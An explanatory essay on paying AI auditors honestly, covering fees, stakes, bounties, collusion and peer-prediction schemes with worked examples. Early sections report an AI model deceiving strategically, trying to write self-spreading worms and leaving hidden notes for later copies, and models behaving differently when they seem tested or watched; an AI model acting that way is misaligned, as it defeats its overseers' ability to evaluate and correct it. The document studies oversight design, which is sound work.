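# Paying for honest AI audits: what stakes, bounties and auditor fees achieve, and where they fail

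## What an AI auditor is paid to report, and why honesty is in doubt

In an AI audit, an outside auditor examines an AI developer's models or practices and reports the result to people who cannot examine them themselves. Finance, food safety and aviation have had auditors for decades, but AI has few. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) estimated that only a few hundred people work full-time on outside safety assessment of the most capable models. Whoever pays these auditors gains some influence over what they write. A different way of paying them might make their reports more honest, or it might only change what is wrong with them.

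A 2025 case illustrates most of the difficulties. Before releasing Claude Opus 4, its developer Anthropic contracted Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, to examine an early version. Apollo found that this version engaged in strategic deception more than any other leading model it had studied. In some tests, the model tried to write self-spreading computer worms and left hidden notes for later copies of itself. Apollo advised against deploying that version, inside the company or outside it.

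Anthropic printed the advice in the safety document released with the model, and called the increase in such behaviour over an earlier model highly concerning. It attributed most of the problem to the early version being too ready to obey harmful instructions, a fault it had not yet corrected when Apollo ran its tests. Anthropic then released the final version without results from Apollo's tests on it, after its own similar tests had convinced it that the model now behaved roughly like others already in use.

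A commentator who had taken part in audits of ordinary IT systems objected, in *Notes on Claude 4 system card*, that auditors normally come back and test again after a fix. Many easy findings also leave them no time for the hard ones. The same writer noted that Anthropic's policy required it to ask for outside experts' views but not to get their approval. So Anthropic decided what to do about the warning, and would also decide whether Apollo saw the next model. It did bring Apollo back, for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. That speaks well of Anthropic but is weak evidence about auditing in general, because there is no public record when a developer quietly drops an auditor.

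### The developer, the auditor and the reader

The developer sees the most of its own model and has the most to lose if a problem is reported. In September 2026 OpenAI held back its model GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised concerns, as Beaumont reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026). An outside auditor's report of the same problem would have held back the launch too. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (2026), Jackson approved of the decision but argued that a private company should not be the one making it.

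The auditor sees only what the developer lets it see. At the end of 2025, according to Brundage and colleagues, most outside assessors had the same access as an ordinary user, who can send a model a prompt and read the answer. Those with more access worked under confidential contracts, and the developer could influence the timing and scope of the work and what was published. Access has since widened in places, and in October 2026 Anthropic began to give a team from the non-profit METR access close to an employee's. The auditor still knows better than the developer how hard it looked for problems.

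Readers of the report may be customers choosing a model, insurers, investors, regulators or members of the public. They see the published text, often in summary, and have usually neither chosen nor paid the auditor. Full publication would not solve this. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives the usual reason, which is that some of the relevant information would help attackers and some is commercially sensitive.

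By convention, a company conducts a first-party audit of itself, a customer or other contract partner conducts a second-party audit, and someone independent conducts a third-party audit. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Outsider Oversight* that an audit by a consultant whom the company hires and pays is hard to classify. Some people would call it a third-party audit, while others would say that the fee disqualifies it.

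### Findings and clean reports

An auditor can deliver either a finding, which is a report that a specific flaw exists, or a clean report, which is a report that the auditor found no serious flaw.

Others can usually reproduce an auditor's finding. If a certain prompt makes a model write a worm, the auditor can give the developer the prompt to run. A buyer can therefore pay for a finding on delivery, with little need to trust the seller. Somebody still has to judge how much a flaw matters, though. Anthropic accepted Apollo's observations but said that the artificial test scenarios left the real level of risk uncertain. Findings about conduct are harder to reproduce. If managers cut a safety test short, the evidence is in internal files and people's memories.

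Nobody can directly test whether a clean audit report is correct. Suppose an auditor holds 5,000 test conversations with a model and sees no failures. If the model fails in a share *p* of conversations, the chance of seeing none is (1 − *p*)^5000. This drops below 5 per cent only when *p* exceeds about 6 in 10,000, so the audit is good evidence only against failure rates above that level. A model that fails once in 10,000 conversations would pass about 60 per cent of the time, then fail about a thousand times in ten million conversations with the public.

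The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use, which is doubtful. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that some failures may appear only after release, in real use. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends treating test results as lower bounds on what a model can do, since a better prompt might bring out more. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that a model lacked the abilities it would need to scheme against its developers. The outside reviewers objected that the company relied almost entirely on behavioural tests and never argued that such tests were enough for so serious a claim. The UK's AI Security Institute, quoted in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), has said that evaluations cannot currently certify that a system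 is safe.

When Apollo tested Claude Opus 4.6, it found no instance of egregious misalignment, but the model often remarked that it was in a test. The gentic.news article *The Hidden Challenge of AI Evaluation* reports that Apollo concluded it could not learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. Apollo declined to present the lack of a finding as a clean result. An auditor that wanted another contract could have reported only "no egregious misalignment found", which would have been true but misleading.

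A clean report may turn out to be wrong when the model later does harm that the auditor had ruled out. Even then, the auditor can argue that the flaw appeared after the audit, because developers change their models constantly. Brundage and colleagues note that a conclusion that was accurate at the time of the audit can mislead within weeks. Anyone who wants to penalise a false clean report must therefore show that the flaw was there when the auditor looked.

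### Ways to pay

In the simplest arrangement, called auditee-pays, the developer pays the auditor a fee. For example, a developer might choose a testing firm, agree on a price of $300,000 and a list of questions, and get a report six weeks later. The next year it can choose the same firm again or try another. Anthropic's 2026 agreement with the consultancy Accenture is of this type. Stanciuc (2026) noted in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Accenture was already the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool. Anthropic would prefer pooled or government money, and conceded in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that no settled system for funding such work exists. A contract should promise the fee whatever the result, but Brundage and colleagues observe that this is not enough while the auditor believes that future work depends on a favourable result.

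The fee can instead come from a regulator, or from a fund that all developers pay a levy into. With a fund, a regulator chooses each auditor by lot and pays it a fixed sum, so a developer that dislikes a report has no say in who audits it next year. Researchers tried a similar arrangement with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. For AI, Brundage and colleagues also list insurers and large business customers as possible payers, but they recommend none of these models because there is little evidence on how well any of them works.

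A bounty pays for a result, not for hours worked. For example, a developer might offer $20,000 to the first person who gets its model to explain how to make a nerve agent. A student submits a prompt, and the developer's staff run it, see that it works, and pay the student. Bounties work well for reports of a flaw but are nearly useless for reports that no flaw was found, because an unclaimed prize may mean that the model is sound or that the prize was too small to attract skilled people.

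With a stake, the auditor deposits $1 million of its own money when it signs a report that a model's safeguards hold. If a panel decides within two years that the safeguards did not hold when the report was signed, the auditor loses the deposit, a penalty called slashing. The stake puts a direct price on a false clean report, but it depends heavily on the panel.

An insurer is in much the same position as an auditor with a stake, because it studies a developer's risks, sets a premium, and pays for whatever harm it failed to foresee. Brundage and colleagues think this makes insurers well suited to pay auditors, though they add that some insurers have responded to AI by excluding it from their policies. An auditor's reputation is also an informal stake, but its size is hard to know, and the auditor loses it only if people hear about the mistake.

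### How payment goes wrong

Moral hazard is shirking or slanting a report because others cannot see the effort or the truth. For example, an auditor hired to run 5,000 test conversations might run 500, find nothing, and write the same paragraph it would have written after running all 5,000. Paying the auditor from a pool does not solve this problem, because it removes the incentive to please the developer without adding one to do the work.

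Adverse selection occurs when the terms on offer attract worse auditors or riskier clients and drive away better ones. If every audit pays the same modest fee, it may cover the costs of a firm that ticks boxes but not those of one that investigates, so after a few years mostly box-tickers remain. A similar problem arises among developers when outsiders cannot tell good safety work from bad, because careless developers can make the same claims as careful ones while spending less. Auditor shopping, a client's search for the auditor most likely to report in its favour, speeds up adverse selection.

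Collusion is an agreement, open or tacit, to report something other than the truth. In open collusion, a developer might promise an auditor a two-year contract for leaving a failed test out of the report. Tacit collusion can arise without any conversation. Brundage and colleagues describe assessors who depend on good relations with a developer for access to its next model, and who may therefore feel pressure to avoid or soften a damaging conclusion. Even a charity that takes no fee can face this pressure, because access is itself a reward. Auditors can also collude with each other, for instance by filing matching reports when they expect to be rewarded for agreeing.

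Gaming the reward means meeting its terms without supplying what the payer wanted. A bounty hunter can find one flaw, word the prompt six ways, and claim six prizes. Developers can also game an audit by training a model on questions they know the auditor will ask. In a related example from Raji and colleagues, the facial recognition company Clearview AI advertised perfect accuracy across demographic groups under a method it attributed to the American Civil Liberties Union, while it faced legal action in several places over how it had gathered its photographs.

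### Errors that money does not cure

Many wrong reports are honest mistakes. Researchers at the non-profit lab Transluce found in August 2026 that leading models behaved somewhat differently depending on who seemed to be asking, and answered more cautiously when the user appeared to work for an AI lab. Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (2026) that the effects were small on average and that newer models no longer showed visible signs of them. If such a model misleads an auditor, the auditor has not lied or shirked, and a larger fee would not have prevented the error.

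Other reports are accurate but cover too little. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested facial recognition products for years without measuring how error rates differed between demographic groups. According to Raji and colleagues, it therefore missed that some systems misidentified Asian and African American people up to 100 times as often as white men. New York City passed a law in 2021 that requires audits of AI hiring tools. The Center for Democracy and Technology writes in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that the law's scope seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much.

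Poor access has similar effects, and more documents may not improve it. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, and that auditors mainly need to talk to people. But he also worried that auditors who have a desk in the building and go to the Friday drinks come to like the staff and find it harder to criticise them, which can happen without anyone paying them to be lenient.

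A panel deciding whether to confiscate an auditor's deposit may be unable to tell a lie from bad luck. If it punishes both alike, a careful auditor with limited access will want a much higher fee or will refuse the job, and the auditors who accept may be those who worry least about being wrong. Refusals can also help, because a developer that cannot find an auditor willing to sign may have to give auditors more access.

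### Kinds of evidence

Theoretical models show how large a reward or penalty must be, and even how to pay for reports that nobody can check, but only for auditors who behave as the models assume. The Gujarat experiment changed the terms for working auditors at randomly chosen factories, so it can show cause and effect, though only for one trade in one place and for pollution that a second inspector could measure again. In laboratory experiments, researchers know the truth and can vary one incentive at a time, but the sums are small and the participants know they are being studied. Records of older audit markets, bounty and whistleblower programmes, and systems in which reporters stake money cover large sums over many years, but they include only the lies that somebody caught and seldom allow a fair comparison. The first cases from AI are the most directly relevant, but they are few, recent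 and known mainly from what developers and auditors chose to publish.

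## Theory: how large a stake or reward must be when lies can be caught

Suppose an auditor finds a serious flaw in a developer's model but signs a clean report anyway. Because of the clean report, the developer keeps hiring the auditor for ten years at $300,000 a year, so the auditor's gain from lying, *G*, is $3 million, ignoring costs and interest. The auditor had to deposit a stake *S* before signing. A panel later reviews the report and discovers the lie with probability *p*. If it does, the auditor loses the stake and never gets the $3 million.

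On average, lying earns the auditor (1 − *p*)*G* − *pS*. Telling the truth earns it nothing extra and costs it nothing, so honesty pays when

*S* ≥ *G*(1 − *p*)/*p*

The stake must be at least $12 million if the panel discovers one lie in five, and at least $147 million if it discovers one in fifty, even though the auditor stands to gain the same amount in both cases.

Alves, Stephens and colleagues (2026), in *EigenAI*, state the same condition for a system in which operators run AI models for customers and stake money on the output. The customer's request fixes the hardware, the software and the random seed, so anyone who repeats the computation gets the same output, and a single mismatch proves the operator cheated. The chance of discovery then depends mainly on how often someone checks. A panel can rarely repeat the audit of a whole model so exactly, and a second team may miss the same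 flaw as the first.

Writing a bigger penalty into a contract costs less than checking more reports, so simple models of this kind tend to favour rare checks and ruinous penalties. *Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle* notes that the economist James Mirrlees derived such a result in 1974, and that it became known as the "burn them in oil" solution. It adds that governments hold back from this solution because people expect a punishment to fit the crime. A $147 million stake on a $300,000 audit would meet the same resistance.

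### When honest auditors lose their stakes

Panels also make mistakes in the other direction. Suppose an honest auditor has a probability *q* of losing its stake, perhaps because the flaw appeared after the audit or because no reasonable search would have found it. Honesty now costs *qS* on average, and it pays only when

*S* ≥ *G*(1 − *p*)/(*p* − *q*)

With *p* at 0.2 and *q* at 0.05, the necessary stake rises from $12 million to $16 million. When *q* reaches *p*, an auditor is as likely to lose its money after an honest report as after a false one, so no stake gives it a reason to be honest. The table shows the smallest stake that deters a lie worth $3 million.

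| Chance that the panel discovers a lie | No honest auditor punished | 1 in 100 punished | 5 in 100 punished |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $3.0 million | $3.1 million | $3.3 million |
| 20% | $12 million | $12.6 million | $16 million |
| 10% | $27 million | $30 million | $54 million |
| 2% | $147 million | $294 million | no stake works |

Wrongly punishing honest auditors has little effect on the required stake when the panel is good at catching lies, but when the panel is bad at it, wrongly punishing even one honest auditor in a hundred doubles the stake.

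The honest auditor will want to be paid for this risk. With a $16 million stake and a 5 per cent chance of wrongly losing it, the auditor expects to lose $800,000 per audit. If the panel holds the stake for two years, and the auditor could have earned 5 per cent a year more on it elsewhere, the auditor forgoes another $1.6 million. Covering both amounts raises the price of a $300,000 audit to $2.7 million.

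If the developer or the fund refuses to pay this much, the stake itself causes adverse selection. Suppose the stake is set at $10 million, which is too low, and the fee covers only the work. An honest auditor expects to lose $500,000 and turns the job down. An auditor that plans to lie expects to gain $400,000, because on average it makes $2.4 million from lying and loses $2 million of its stake. Both would have applied if no stake were required, so this stake drives away only the honest auditor.

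Auditors can also protect themselves by refusing to sign clean reports. If they lose money for missing a flaw but not for raising a false alarm, a large stake gives them a reason to call every model unsafe.

### Bonds, future fees and shallow pockets

Economists discussed deposits against dishonesty long before anyone proposed them for AI. In *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, Becker and Stigler (1974) proposed deterring bribery among police officers and inspectors by having them post a bond that they would forfeit for misconduct. They also proposed paying enforcers more than they could earn elsewhere, so that they would have something to lose if dismissed. A high salary works like a stake that the employer puts up on the employee's behalf.

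Linda DeAngelo applied similar reasoning to company auditors in *Auditor Size and Audit Quality* (1981). An auditor's future earnings from its other clients serve as collateral, so a large firm has more to lose from a scandal than a small one. Suppose an auditor has twenty equally profitable clients, one of which will leave unless it gets a false clean report. All twenty will leave if the lie comes out. The auditor loses one client for certain if it is honest and risks losing all twenty if it lies, so it gains from lying only if the chance of discovery is below one in twenty. That threshold rises to one in three for an auditor with three clients, and an auditor with a single client gains from lying unless discovery is certain.

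Few companies build the most capable AI models, so their auditors have closer to three clients than twenty. The calculation also assumes that clients leave an auditor known for leniency, but some developers might seek one out.

Steven Shavell described another limit in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). People who cannot pay for all the harm they might do have too little reason to be careful. An auditor with $2 million in assets loses the same amount whether the fine is $2 million or $12 million. Losing $2 million deters a lie worth $3 million only if the chance of discovery is at least 60 per cent. A deposit paid in advance stops the auditor from spending or hiding the money, but it excludes auditors that cannot raise it. An investor could put up the stake instead, but would then bear the loss and need its own way to keep the auditor honest.

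### Outbidding a bribe

A developer can also pay an auditor directly to stay silent. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) models organisations with three levels: a principal who wants information, a supervisor who has it, and an agent whom the information is about. In one example, the principal is a company, the supervisor is its auditor, and the agent is a firm the company is taking over.

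If the principal can see all payments, it can pay the supervisor a fixed wage, and the supervisor then has no reason to lie. Hidden payments can create such a reason. In Tirole's illustration, an engineer samples a worker's output and reports the number of faulty pieces to a manager, who cannot check the count. The engineer and the worker can agree on whichever report earns them the most money in total, then split it. The manager learns nothing from the report and would do better not to employ the engineer.

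The manager regains some control if evidence of quality appears later, because the engineer's pay can depend on it. If the supervisor does not mind risk and can take on the whole financial result, as an insurer roughly does, hidden payments do no damage. Tirole expected most hidden payments to be favours rather than money, and argued that long relationships make them easier to arrange. He thought this helped explain why organisations use outside consultants and rotate civil servants. The same argument counts against long partnerships between AI auditors and developers, even though these would give auditors the deepest knowledge of a developer's systems.

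A reward for adverse findings can outweigh a bribe, but it has to be large. *Corruption and optimal law enforcement* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2001) gives the example of an inspector who catches an offender facing a $10,000 fine. The inspector's silence would save the offender $10,000. The state discovers one bribe in ten and then fines both parties $10,000, so their expected fines total $2,000. To stop the bribe, the state has to offer the inspector at least $8,000 for reporting the offence, because at any lower reward some bribe would leave both parties better off.

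By the same calculation, if an adverse report would cost an AI developer $50 million by delaying a launch, and a bribe would expose the developer and the auditor to a combined $5 million in expected penalties, the auditor's reward for the finding would have to be $45 million.

Punishing the developer more harshly for unsafe conduct can make collusion more expensive to prevent. In *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency*, Kofman and Lawarree (1993) point out that a manager who faces a bigger punishment will offer the auditor a bigger bribe. Their model includes external auditors, who cost money but never collude. For AI, that assumption is in doubt. In *On the optimality of allowing collusion*, Kofman and Lawarree (1996) add that the principal cannot tell honest auditors from dishonest ones and so has to reward both for refusing bribes, which can cost more than tolerating some collusion.

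A developer can also pay the auditor not to look. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, distinguish this from an agreement to misreport what the auditor has seen. A deal not to look would be hard to prove, because there is no suppressed finding to uncover.

### Rewards that invite false accusations

Large rewards tempt inspectors to accuse the innocent. A false accuser collects the reward unless the state discovers the truth and fines him, so the stake condition applies again, with the reward in place of *G*. In Polinsky and Shavell's example, the state discovers six false accusations in a hundred and the fine is $10,000. False accusation is profitable once the reward exceeds $638, but a reward below $8,000 is too small to rule out bribes.

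In that example, the state's best reward is calculated to be $638. At that level, nobody makes false accusations, but offenders who are caught pay bribes of $7,546. If inspectors are weaker bargainers and have fewer chances to accuse innocent people, the best reward rises to $9,600. That reward stops bribery, but inspectors who have a chance to frame someone extort $9,386 from the victim.

Polinsky and Shavell also conclude that the state should not punish extortion, which they admit is surprising. Their reason is that an inspector who can no longer take money to stay silent will make the false accusation instead, which leaves the victim worse off. They accept that this might not hold if inspectors have to work to set up a false case, or if victims cannot tell a serious threat from a bluff.

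The conflict between the two kinds of corruption eases when false accusations are easy to expose. If the state discovered 90 per cent of them, the same $10,000 fine would deter false accusations even with a reward of up to $90,000, far above the $8,000 needed to stop bribes. False accusations are easy to expose when others can try to reproduce the finding, but usually not when the finding is about managers' conduct. Large rewards are therefore much safer for a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards than for a report of misconduct. This holds only if whoever runs the prompt has no reason to deny the result.

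### Shopping for an opinion

Honest auditors can still produce a misleading public record if the developer chooses which of their reports to publish. Suppose each of three auditors has a 20 per cent chance of wrongly passing an unsafe model, and their errors are independent. A developer that hires all three has a 49 per cent chance of getting at least one clean report, which it can publish while withholding the others. A stake that deters lying does not prevent this, because all three auditors reported honestly.

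*Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (Skreta and Veldkamp, 2009) models this for credit ratings. In the model, rating agencies are honest but imprecise, and investors do not account for seeing only selected ratings. When an asset is simple, the agencies mostly agree, so the seller gains little by asking several of them. The more complex the asset, the more the ratings differ and the more the best one overstates its quality. Frontier AI models are complex and there is no settled way to test them, so this result is a reason to doubt that competition among auditors will improve their reports.

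In *The Credit Ratings Game* (2012), Patrick Bolton, Xavier Freixas and Joel Shapiro model rating agencies that can also inflate their ratings, which wins them business but risks their reputation. They found that competition can make matters worse, because it gives sellers more ratings to choose from. Agencies also inflate more in booms, when more buyers take ratings at face value and failures are less likely to expose the agencies. They favoured making the seller pay before it learns the rating, and publishing every rating. An AI regulator could copy both rules by requiring developers to register each audit before it starts.

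### Effort follows the reward

An auditor does several tasks, and a payer can usually measure only some of them. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that strong rewards for the measurable tasks draw effort away from the others, so a flat wage may work better. An auditor who gets $20,000 for each prompt that defeats a model's safeguards has little reason to spend a month asking engineers how they decide when a model is ready.

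Polinsky and Shavell give the example of a police officer who will not help with a colleague's investigation because the colleague would collect the reward. They also warn that enforcers can waste effort, because each ignores that catching an offender leaves fewer for the others. Several bounty hunters may spend weeks on the same easy flaw when only one can be paid for it.

Enforcers who are paid for each offender they catch also earn less when deterrence works. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?*, a paper on private law enforcement, argues that this can make intensive monitoring impossible to sustain, because enforcers foresee the loss.

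### Adversarial and vigilant incentives

*Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2024) applied this problem to AI auditing. In its model, every AI company must use a private auditor, and each auditor decides whether to do good or bad work. Good work costs one unit more than bad work and catches 60 per cent of unsafe companies, while bad work catches none. The government cannot tell good auditors from bad ones, but companies can, and they do so before deciding whether to develop AI safely or cut corners.

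*Both eyes open* describes "adversarial incentives" (called "Bounty Incentives" in its 2023 preprint), under which the government pays an auditor only for catching unsafe companies. A good auditor deters companies from behaving unsafely, so it catches nobody and loses the one unit it spent. A bad auditor also catches nobody, but it has spent nothing.

Under vigilant incentives, the government pays every auditor 1.2 units and takes the money back from any auditor that let an unsafe company through. A good auditor whose companies behave well ends up 0.2 units ahead. A bad auditor, whose companies cut corners, loses the payment and ends up with nothing. The payment works much like a stake, except that the government provides it.

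Bova et al. simulated 50 auditors and 50 companies that tend to copy whichever of their peers are doing best. They focused mainly on cases where a company profits from cutting corners but society would prefer it not to. With adversarial incentives, no auditor invested in good work in the long run, and companies behaved as if there were no auditing. Spending more on these incentives did not help. With vigilant incentives, many auditors did good work and many companies became safe. The improvement was incomplete, partly because some companies stayed reckless whatever the auditor did. A good auditor facing only such companies misses too many of them to keep its payment, and loses 0.57 units on average in the model.

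The result depends heavily on what each party knows. If companies could not judge their auditor's quality, some would misjudge it and be caught, and paying auditors per catch would again reward good work. AI developers probably can judge it, since they watch their auditors at work, but less accurately than the companies in the model.

The assumption about the government is harder to accept. The model sets *p* to 1, meaning that the government always finds out when an auditor has missed something. If it found out only one time in five, a bad auditor would keep its money four times out of five. A payment of 1.2 would then be too small, and it would have to exceed five units to make good work worthwhile. Bova et al. do say that vigilant incentives require a government able to monitor AI companies independently, but it is unclear how much such a government would need auditors. They respond that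 direct regulation would stop more unsafe behaviour but would also slow companies down where the risks are low, whereas private auditors would give up in those cases.

Bova et al. exempt ordinary bug bounties from their criticism because a company that offers a bounty wants to know about its flaws and seldom suffers a penalty when someone reports one. They expect trouble if a regulator starts punishing companies based on bounty results. They also found that vigilant incentives helped less with about 10 AI companies than with 50, which is discouraging because the industry has so few leading developers.

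### Reputation in place of a stake

An auditor that files a bad report can lose future work as well as its stake. *A Repeated-Game Framework for Incentives in Decentralized Infrastructure Protocols* (Qazi, August 2026) works out how the two penalties combine in networks that pay independent suppliers for storage, wireless coverage or computing. Each supplier posts a stake, and one that fails a check loses some or all of it and goes on probation at lower pay.

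Qazi requires the money a supplier loses at once, plus the present value of the earnings it loses later, to be at least the gain from cheating divided by the detection gap. The detection gap is a cheat's chance of failing the check minus an honest supplier's chance (*p* − *q* above). In Qazi's model, a supplier that fails the check keeps what it saved by cheating, so the penalty needed in the earlier example rises from $16 million to $20 million. If failing would also cost the auditor $12 million in future earnings, a stake of $8 million is enough.

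How much a stake can do on its own depends on how much more likely cheating is to fail the check than honest work. Cryptographic proofs expose a storage company that has deleted its customers' files almost every time, so a modest stake suffices. Where nearby devices have to confirm a supplier's location, they may collude, so the network needs both a stake and the threat of lost earnings. Qazi considers sampled AI output the hardest case. As cheap imitations improve, the gap in failure rates shrinks towards zero, the necessary stake grows beyond what anyone could post, and the network has to rely mainly on reputation. If some profitable way of cheating is no more likely to fail the check than honest work, no combination of stakes and rewards that depends only on passing or failing will prevent it. A lazy auditor's clean report on a model with a well-hidden flaw may well be in this category,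 since a careful auditor would also have reported no flaw.

Relying on reputation also costs money, because suppliers must earn enough in good standing to fear losing it. In one of Qazi's examples, honest work costs a supplier 10 units per period, and it could earn 2 elsewhere. It can stake at most 10, which is half the penalty required. The network has to pay it 13.5 units on probation and about 24 in good standing. A payer that wanted the same leverage over an AI auditor would have to pay it more than double its costs every year.

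The threat also fails if a disgraced supplier can start again under a new name, so Qazi assumes that re-entry costs at least as much as sitting out the probation. Individual experts might escape probation more easily, by leaving one auditing firm and founding another. More fundamentally, the auditors in this model always tell the truth, and only the suppliers they check can cheat. The result therefore applies to auditors only if someone else checks them.

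### A panel of staked auditors

One way to do that is to have auditors check each other. *Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills* (Shen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents such a system for "skills", packages of instructions and tools that AI agents can load. At least five auditors examine each new skill and vote on whether it is safe. Votes from auditors with good records count more. Auditors who vote with the majority earn a fee, and those who vote against it lose twice the base fee from their stakes. If a skill later proves malicious, the auditors who approved it lose money and reputation.

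The researchers simulated 20 auditors, 15 honest and 5 malicious, over 600 rounds, drawing five for each round. Every auditor started with 100 tokens, gained 0.56 for a correct vote and lost 1.12 for an incorrect one. Honest auditors finished with an average of 189 tokens, and auditors who were right 80 per cent of the time finished with 148. Malicious auditors who voted correctly 30 per cent of the time lost all their tokens. Stealthier ones, who cheated in half of their rounds, fell to 35.

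These outcomes follow almost directly from the payments. When the penalty is twice the reward, an auditor gains money if it is right more than two-thirds of the time and loses money if it is right less often. The simulation shows how quickly a bad auditor runs out of money if the system knows which votes are correct.

The system can determine this only while most of the voting power is honest. Shen and colleagues prove that honesty is an auditor's best strategy by assuming that the other 19 auditors vote truthfully, so the majority is always right. But if five of 20 auditors are malicious and the system draws panels of five at random, malicious auditors will outnumber honest ones on about 7 per cent of panels. Giving less weight to auditors with poor records reduces this danger, but only after the malicious auditors have built up such records. Until then, a malicious majority can approve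 a dangerous skill and collect its fees, while the honest minority pays the penalty. The minority gets some money back if someone later proves it right, though Shen and colleagues concede that this may not cover its losses. In separate simulations, voting became more accurate over time with up to 40 per cent of auditors colluding, the highest share they tried.

The proof also assumes that nobody offers a bribe larger than the penalty. In the simulation, an auditor who votes falsely against an honest majority forgoes the 0.56-token audit fee and loses another 1.12 tokens, so any bribe above 1.68 tokens, only three times the fee, would tempt it. If panel members' votes count equally, a developer who bribes three of them could pay each one even less, because the three would form the majority and escape the immediate penalty.

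Raising the penalty would make bribes more expensive, but it would also drive away useful auditors. When Shen and colleagues set the penalty at four times the base fee, an auditor who was right 80 per cent of the time lost about 65 tokens over 600 rounds. A higher penalty also wouldn't help against errors that the auditors share. If they all rely on the same scanning tool and it misses an attack, they will all vote for a dangerous skill, and the system will pay them all.

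## Theory: paying for reports that nobody can check

Suppose an auditor signs a clean report on a model whose hidden flaw has a one in a thousand chance of causing a catastrophe before the auditor gets its stake back. If only a catastrophe would reveal the flaw, *p* in the stake condition is 0.001, and deterring a lie that earns the auditor $3 million takes a stake of about $3 billion. The stake has to be this large because an auditor that lied or did no work would nearly always get it back.

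The payer could have a panel judge the report without waiting for a catastrophe, but the panel's members would also need a reason to be honest. Checking takes them effort too, and they may gain from a particular answer. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, point out that rating the raters only moves the problem up one level. They looked for a way to set reporters' pay using only the reports.

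### Paying one auditor by another's report

Their method, called peer prediction, was meant for product reviews, but its numerical example also works for audits. Suppose half of all models are sound and half are flawed. An auditor gets a good impression 85 per cent of the time when examining a sound model and 45 per cent of the time when examining a flawed one. Two auditors, A and B, separately examine the same model and report whether it is safe.

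The chance that B has a good impression is 71 per cent if A has a good one and 54 per cent if A has a bad one. Paying the auditors for agreeing would therefore fail, because even an auditor with a bad impression would expect the other to say "safe" and would say it too.

Under peer prediction, the payer takes A's report and calculates how likely it makes each possible report from B. The payer then waits for B's report and pays A more if A's report had made it likely. One suitable formula is

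payment = $150,000 + $100,000 × ln(*q*)

where *q* is the probability that A's report implied for what B actually said. If A says "safe", for example, *q* is 0.71 when B says "safe" and 0.29 when B says "unsafe". The payments to A, rounded to the nearest thousand, are:

| | B says "safe" | B says "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|
| A says "safe" | $116,000 | $26,000 |
| A says "unsafe" | $88,000 | $73,000 |

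Suppose A has a bad impression and expects B to be honest. A earns $81,000 on average by saying "unsafe" and $74,000 by saying "safe". After a good impression, A earns $90,000 by saying "safe" and $84,000 by saying "unsafe". The same is true for B, so honesty is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither auditor can earn more on average by changing its behaviour alone.

Unfortunately, saying "safe" about every model is also an equilibrium. If B does this, A earns $116,000 by doing the same and only $88,000 by saying "unsafe". Two honest auditors earn an average of $87,000 each, so both would rather always say "safe", and neither would need to examine anything. Always saying "unsafe" is a third equilibrium, but it pays only $73,000.

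The incentive to do the work is also weak. If B is honest, A earns about $84,500 by saying "safe" without looking, only $2,400 less than by looking and reporting honestly. Miller and colleagues show that the payer can fix this by increasing the differences between payments proportionally. If an audit costs $50,000, the differences have to be about 21 times as large, so the best and worst payments are $1.9 million apart. That gap would have to be about $40 million to outweigh the $3 million that an auditor might gain by pleasing the developer. Larger differences also make the dishonest equilibrium more attractive. When they are 21 times as large, each auditor gains about $600,000 per audit by always saying "safe", and also saves the cost of the work.

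Miller and colleagues suggest several defences. With at least three auditors, the payer can have them fund each other's rewards, so that colluding cannot raise everyone's reward. This removes the bonus for always saying "safe", but auditors who do so still save the $50,000. The payer can also wait until everyone has reported and then choose at random which reports to compare. If the pattern of reports looks suspicious, the payer can hire an outside expert, but this relies on someone who can tell whether a model is safe, which the method was meant to make unnecessary.

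The payer also has to know how common flaws are and how often auditors miss them. Miller and colleagues suggest estimating these rates from past ratings. A film website has millions of ratings, but there are few past audits of frontier models, and for most of them nobody knows whether the auditors were right.

Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, removed this requirement by asking each person for an answer and a prediction of how others will answer. Answers score highest when they are more common than people predicted. If 40 per cent of auditors say "unsafe" when the average prediction was 25 per cent, that answer scores well, even though most auditors said "safe". Accurate predictions also earn points. The method works because people treat their own impression as evidence about other people's. An auditor who has seen a flaw gives a higher estimate of how many colleagues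 have seen it than an auditor who has not. It therefore expects "unsafe" to be more common than the average prediction.

This protects honest minorities much better than paying for agreement does, and *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* found that it also made survey respondents more truthful. But the proof needs a large number of respondents, and a frontier model may have only two or three auditors. If they all skip the audit, report "safe" and predict that everyone else will too, no answer is surprising and they all score zero, but they again save the cost of the audit.

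### Jurors and a bribe that costs nothing

Many blockchain projects settle disputed facts by a cruder method, a vote among jurors. The jurors post stakes and gain or lose money depending on whether they side with the majority, as on the panels that Shen and colleagues propose for AI skills. Jurors are supposed to vote for the truth because they expect the others to do the same. But a juror who is the only one to notice an obscure flaw loses money by reporting it.

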